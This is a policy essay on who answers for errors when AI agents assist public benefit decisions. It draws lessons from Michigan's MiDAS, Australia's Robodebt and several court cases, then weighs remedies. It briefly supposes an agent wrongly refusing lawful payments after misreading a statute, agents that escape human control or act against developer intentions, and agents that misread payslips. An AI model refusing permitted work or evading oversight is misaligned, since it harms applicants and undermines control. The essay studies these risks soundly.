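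The state had a financial reason not to hurry. Michigan Public reports that the fund receiving penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016, and that lawmakers used $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. The refunds did not repair all the harm, because some people had already lost their homes or gone bankrupt, as Carr describes. Bauserman and others had sued for damages in state court in 2015. The state argued that they could not claim damages, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022. A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)).

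Bridge Michigan reports that about 3,200 people shared the settlement, which works out to roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. They were a small fraction of the 49,910 people whose cases the agency reviewed. Michigan Public (2022) notes that not everyone wrongly accused qualified, partly because of when the state had first taken their money. Karl Williams, one of the three people who started the suit, lost his claim because he missed a six-month deadline.

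### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme to recover welfare overpayments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, investigated the scheme. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Robodebt took the total that an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months, loses her job and claims benefits for the rest of the year:

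| Income per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She correctly reported no income while she was on benefits, but the system would calculate that she had A$13,000 in undeclared income and issue a demand that she repay part of her benefits.

The department had compared tax and welfare records before, but staff then investigated only the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year and asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department set out to examine more than 866,000 possible overpayments and left recipients to disprove them. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The letters gave no telephone number for the team responsible, because the department wanted people to reply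 online.

In a 2015 pilot, only about 40% of people made contact. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

#### Five years of warnings

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging might not fit the law | Sent the cabinet a proposal that did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
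| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists and a national welfare group reported demonstrably wrong debts | Fixed some technical problems and defended the scheme |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme | Gave him a false account of the 2014 advice, after which he found the scheme's rules lawful |
| By mid-2018 | Tribunal members had cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them | Corrected those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income |
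| August 2018 | An outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible | Never had the advice finalised |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | Stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The tribunal cases show most clearly how an appeal system can fail. Appeals worked for the people who made them, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them that the same argument would cancel their own debts.

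Australia's Robodebt scheme raised A$1.7 billion in debts against 443,000 people, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme* reports that a royal commission heard the scheme had led to at least three suicides.

The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the unpaid debts. A first settlement then paid about A$112 million in compensation in 2022, but more than half of the recipients got less than A$300. After the commission found evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, the lawyers demanded more. In June 2026, a court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)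 puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who chose a fixed sum should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

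### Which lessons apply to agents

Both systems treated a discrepancy as proof and a person's silence as agreement. An agent can easily make the same mistakes, for example by denying an application because nobody answered its letter. Both governments also expanded their systems before they knew how often the results were wrong. An office with a new agent can avoid that by auditing a random sample of its cases before giving it more.

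The royal commission called the Robodebt system "extremely rigid" because its rules stayed the same until a person changed them (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). An agent, by contrast, could have read Martin's explanation of her fortnightly pay or asked her employer for the dates, and might have cleared her within days.

The system's rigid rule made the damage easier to trace, because officials could search for every debt that relied on averaging. They can't search for an agent's scattered misreadings in the same way. But agents can also have faults that affect every case, such as those caused by an outdated page in the policy manual, and a model update can suddenly introduce a new fault.

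Australian officials had legal advice that the scheme was probably unlawful, and some of them concealed it. These were the worst failures in the Australian case, and better software would not have prevented them. A department willing to mislead its ombudsman to get a result can also direct an AI agent towards that result.

### Four parties who can blame each other

At least four parties have a part in a decision that an agent helps to make. Each controls something different, and each can plausibly blame another:

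| Party | What it controls | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|
| The institution | Whether to use the agent, for which decisions and with how much review | The supplier, for a product that did not work as promised |
| The official who signs | Whether to accept a particular recommendation | The institution, for giving her too little time or information |
| The software supplier | The tools, instructions and checks around the model | The institution, for its settings, or the developer, for the model's mistake |
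| The model developer | How it trains the model and what uses it permits | The supplier or institution, for using the model in work it was not meant for |

In Dana Reyes's case, four parties could explain the mistake differently and all be right. The county might say that the software overstated her son's wages. The supplier might answer that the county chose to accept payslips of any age and that a worker approved the estimate. The worker might say that she had one minute to check the estimate. The developer could point to terms under which customers should have a person check important decisions.

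Contracts often strengthen these excuses. A supplier may cap its liability at one year's fees and state that the customer makes all final decisions. If a county pays $500,000 a year for an agent and has to spend $5 million to correct a fault, such a cap would leave the county paying at least $4.5 million. But the contract only settles how costs are divided among the companies and agencies that signed it. Reyes did not sign it, so it cannot take away her claim against the county.

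In Michigan, claimants did sue the suppliers. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023) lists three companies and two agency officials among the defendants. InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K* reports that four claimants settled with two of the companies, Fast Enterprises and CSG, for a total of $180,000. Both companies denied responsibility and said they would have won at trial. In the other suit, the state paid $20 million to be shared among about 3,200 people.

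Individual officials have seldom faced serious consequences. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reported on six people whom the royal commission had referred for investigation over Robodebt, and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled another department while it was preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution, because courts could not use their key admissions as evidence. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, a former minister for social services.

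The institution is the best place for a harmed applicant to start, because it chose the software, holds her file and can reverse the decision. In an article in Daily Press about Michigan's new food assistance tool, the law professor Michele Gilman says that officials must not be able to answer "our vendor screwed up". The Michigan Supreme Court took a similar view of the state's liability, holding that the state can be responsible for the actions of its staff and others acting for it, even if they were not following an official policy. The ruling covers only Michigan's constitution, and two of the three dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create such a right to damages.

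An institution can answer for a decision made with software only if it understands how the software works. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who sued Arkansas over an algorithm that cut home care for Medicaid patients, told Axios that for the first year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. Many developers treat such details as trade secrets. An agency can avoid this problem by requiring in the contract that the developer give it access to execution records and help investigate errors.

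### Three cases that are shaping the law

#### A company answers for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued, among other things, that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him.

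A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's defence that its chatbot was a separate party responsible for its own statements. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind other courts, but other companies will struggle to make the same argument.

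A government may have a stronger defence than an airline. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired worker lost six months of his disability pension after following a US government employee's wrong advice about how much he could earn without losing it. The Supreme Court refused to order the government to pay him, because officials' mistakes cannot authorise spending that the law forbids. If an agent wrongly told Reyes that she qualified for SNAP, she might have no right to the money, just as Pintarich could not hold the Australian tax office to its letter.

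#### A supplier as the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software supplier can be liable as well as its customers. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and none hired him. He says Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says employers make the hiring decisions.

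In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another. In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday could be an agent of the employers using its software under anti-discrimination law, because they had allegedly given it the task of rejecting candidates. In May 2025, she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. These rulings let the case go ahead but did not decide whether the software discriminates.

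The same reasoning could apply to a supplier whose agent recommends denials that staff nearly always accept, though it would apply less strongly to one that sells a simple tool for sorting documents. The reasoning depends on anti-discrimination statutes, so a supplier might still owe nothing for an ordinary mistake about someone's wages.

#### An insurer's promise of human judgement

UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023, families of patients sued the insurer in Minnesota, saying it used these estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not decide coverage.

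In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrode them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court could consider whether the company had kept that promise without ruling on Medicare coverage itself. An institution that promises human review may therefore be liable if the review is only nominal.

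The families also say that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and that more than 90% of the denials they appealed were overturned. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which at least 18 would succeed. The share of all denials that were wrong may be below 90%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but the insurer cannot assume that the 9,980 unchallenged denials were right.

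### What reformers propose

#### Treat the institution as the agent's principal

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) examines AI agents through the law on agents and principals. An employer generally answers for what its employees do in their work, and Kolt and other lawyers have considered how far similar ideas can guide the rules for AI agents. The simplest version for an applicant would treat whatever the office's AI agent does as the office's own act, so she would not have to work out which company made the mistake.

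One objection is that an AI agent is not a legal person. It has no money, and a court cannot punish it. Kolt also warns that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives and supervision, may not work well on systems that act very fast and whose decisions are hard to interpret. He therefore wants clear rules on liability and wants outsiders to be able to see what agents do.

A principal can sometimes escape liability when its agent acts without authority. An office might therefore benefit from writing narrow instructions for an AI agent and ignoring what it actually does. Applicants would be better protected if the office were liable for anything the agent did with the access the office gave it.

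#### Build agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break the law even when their users order them to. They suggest that the law could give AI agents duties without giving them rights. They are especially concerned about government, where suing afterwards may be difficult and where officials who refuse unlawful orders have been an important safeguard. That safeguard is lost if those officials are replaced by agents that obey every instruction.

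An agent that compared Robodebt's method with the Social Security Act might have refused to raise a debt from averaged income. But in 2017 the department had internal legal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, so the agent would have had to decide that the department's lawyer was wrong. An agent willing to do that might also refuse lawful payments because it had misread a statute.

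A refusal therefore works best when the request is clearly illegal, such as an instruction to deny an application because of the applicant's race. In a doubtful case, the agent could stop and pass the question to a lawyer outside the team that wants the result. That would at least create a record that the agent had raised the problem.

#### Make someone pay without proof of carelessness

Under ordinary negligence law, a person harmed by a mistake must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. That is difficult if the mistake happened inside a model that even its developer cannot fully explain. Under strict liability, the person would need to prove only that the agent's mistake harmed them.

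The main objection to paying damages only for an agent's errors is that it could favour a worse process. If staff get 10% of cases wrong and an agent gets 5% wrong, the office saves money by keeping the process that harms twice as many people. Applying the same rule to staff and agent errors would avoid this. A public body would also pay the damages from public money, so the cost might hardly affect the officials who chose the system.

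Legislators must also decide which losses people can claim for. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even when they are not at fault. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as a benefit that an agency failed to pay.

#### Require reports of incidents

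Liability is usually decided years after the harm, while a compulsory report could expose a fault when it has affected only a few people. The EU's AI Act includes a duty for suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. After the Medicare portal breach, Australia plans to introduce a reporting duty that would cover models that act against their developer's intentions.

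A reporting rule written for agents that escape human control would miss most casework errors, such as misread payslips. A single wrong estimate hardly warrants a report to a regulator, and the regulator could not read reports of every error. A better trigger would be a pattern, such as several successful appeals for the same reason or the same fault in more than a set number of an office's cases.

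Reports also depend on an institution's willingness to admit mistakes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that Australia consider empowering a public body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also called for departments to publish the rules and algorithms they use so that independent experts can examine them. A fixed formula like Robodebt's is easier to publish than an agent, but an office could still publish the agent's instructions, permissions and audited error rates.

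### A remedy that reaches everyone

Damages compensate people for harm that has already happened. Most applicants first need the office to correct the decision, including those who never complained. Suppose Reyes wins her appeal because the agent treated her son's old payslip as current. The office then needs to find out whether it did the same to others:

1. **Stop the harm.** Staff suspend the step that failed and stop collecting any debts that may depend on it.
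2. **Find every affected case.** They search the execution records for denials that relied on old payslips, whether or not anyone appealed.
3. **Reverse the decisions and their effects.** They restore the benefits and trace what followed from each denial, such as a debt or a record that another agency copied.
4. **Tell people.** Each household receives a letter that explains the mistake, the correction and how to claim for further losses.
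5. **Offer a fresh appeal.** Anyone who disagrees with the correction can take it to a person who had no part in the decision and did not rely on the agent.
6. **Fix the cause.** Staff change the agent's instructions or add a check, then test the change on the cases that went wrong.

#### Finding the cases

The second step is the hardest with an agent. Staff can easily search for old payslips if the agent recorded their dates, but if it misread the dates, a search of its records will miss the people it is meant to find. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of cases outside the search results against the original documents. If they find more errors, they need to widen the search.

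A full recheck may be the only safe choice when errors are common. At ten minutes a case, rechecking the 62,784 cases in Michigan's review would take one person about 10,500 hours, or five years of full-time work. That is a lot of work, but the state spent more than five years defending the lawsuit.

The office should not leave the recheck to the same agent, which may repeat its mistake. A different system can help sort the files, but a person should confirm any result that leaves a denial or a debt in place.

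#### Reversing and telling

To reverse a decision, staff may have to separate findings that the software combined. In most of Michigan's reversed cases, according to the agency, the person had been overpaid but had not committed fraud. The fair correction was to cancel the accusation and the penalties, then work out separately what the person owed, if anything.

Refunds alone may also give people very little. In an early stage of the review, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases, often because it had never collected the penalty (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). People who were owed no refund may still have spent months accused of fraud.

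Letters can also fail to reach people. Robodebt relied on old addresses and online accounts that people had stopped using. Teddy Broe, who sued Michigan with Bauserman, said he had never received the agency's first notices. An office should try several ways of reaching people and pay what it already knows it owes without waiting for an application. Australia's second settlement required people to register by a deadline, and about 125,000 did, while the first had paid around 400,000 people. Any such deadline will exclude some eligible people, though the difference between these figures does not measure how many.

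#### An appeal that starts again

An appeals officer, like an auditor, should form her own view from the original documents and the applicant's account before she reads the agent's reasoning. New facts often matter in appeals. Michigan's judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016, and the agency explained that hearings often bring out information it had not seen.

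The office, not the applicant, should have to produce the evidence. Carr reports that when people challenged MiDAS's accusations, neither the agency nor the state could offer any evidence for them. The royal commission recommended that Australia's welfare agency stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection to continue. Deadlines for appealing should run from the day people learn of the mistake, because they can't contest it before then.

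Finally, someone has to read the appeal decisions together. The royal commission recommended publishing tribunal decisions that raise important legal points and alerting senior officials to them. An office that uses agents could record the reason for every successful appeal and check weekly for recurring reasons. It could then start a search after three reversals over old payslips, rather than correcting cases separately for three years.
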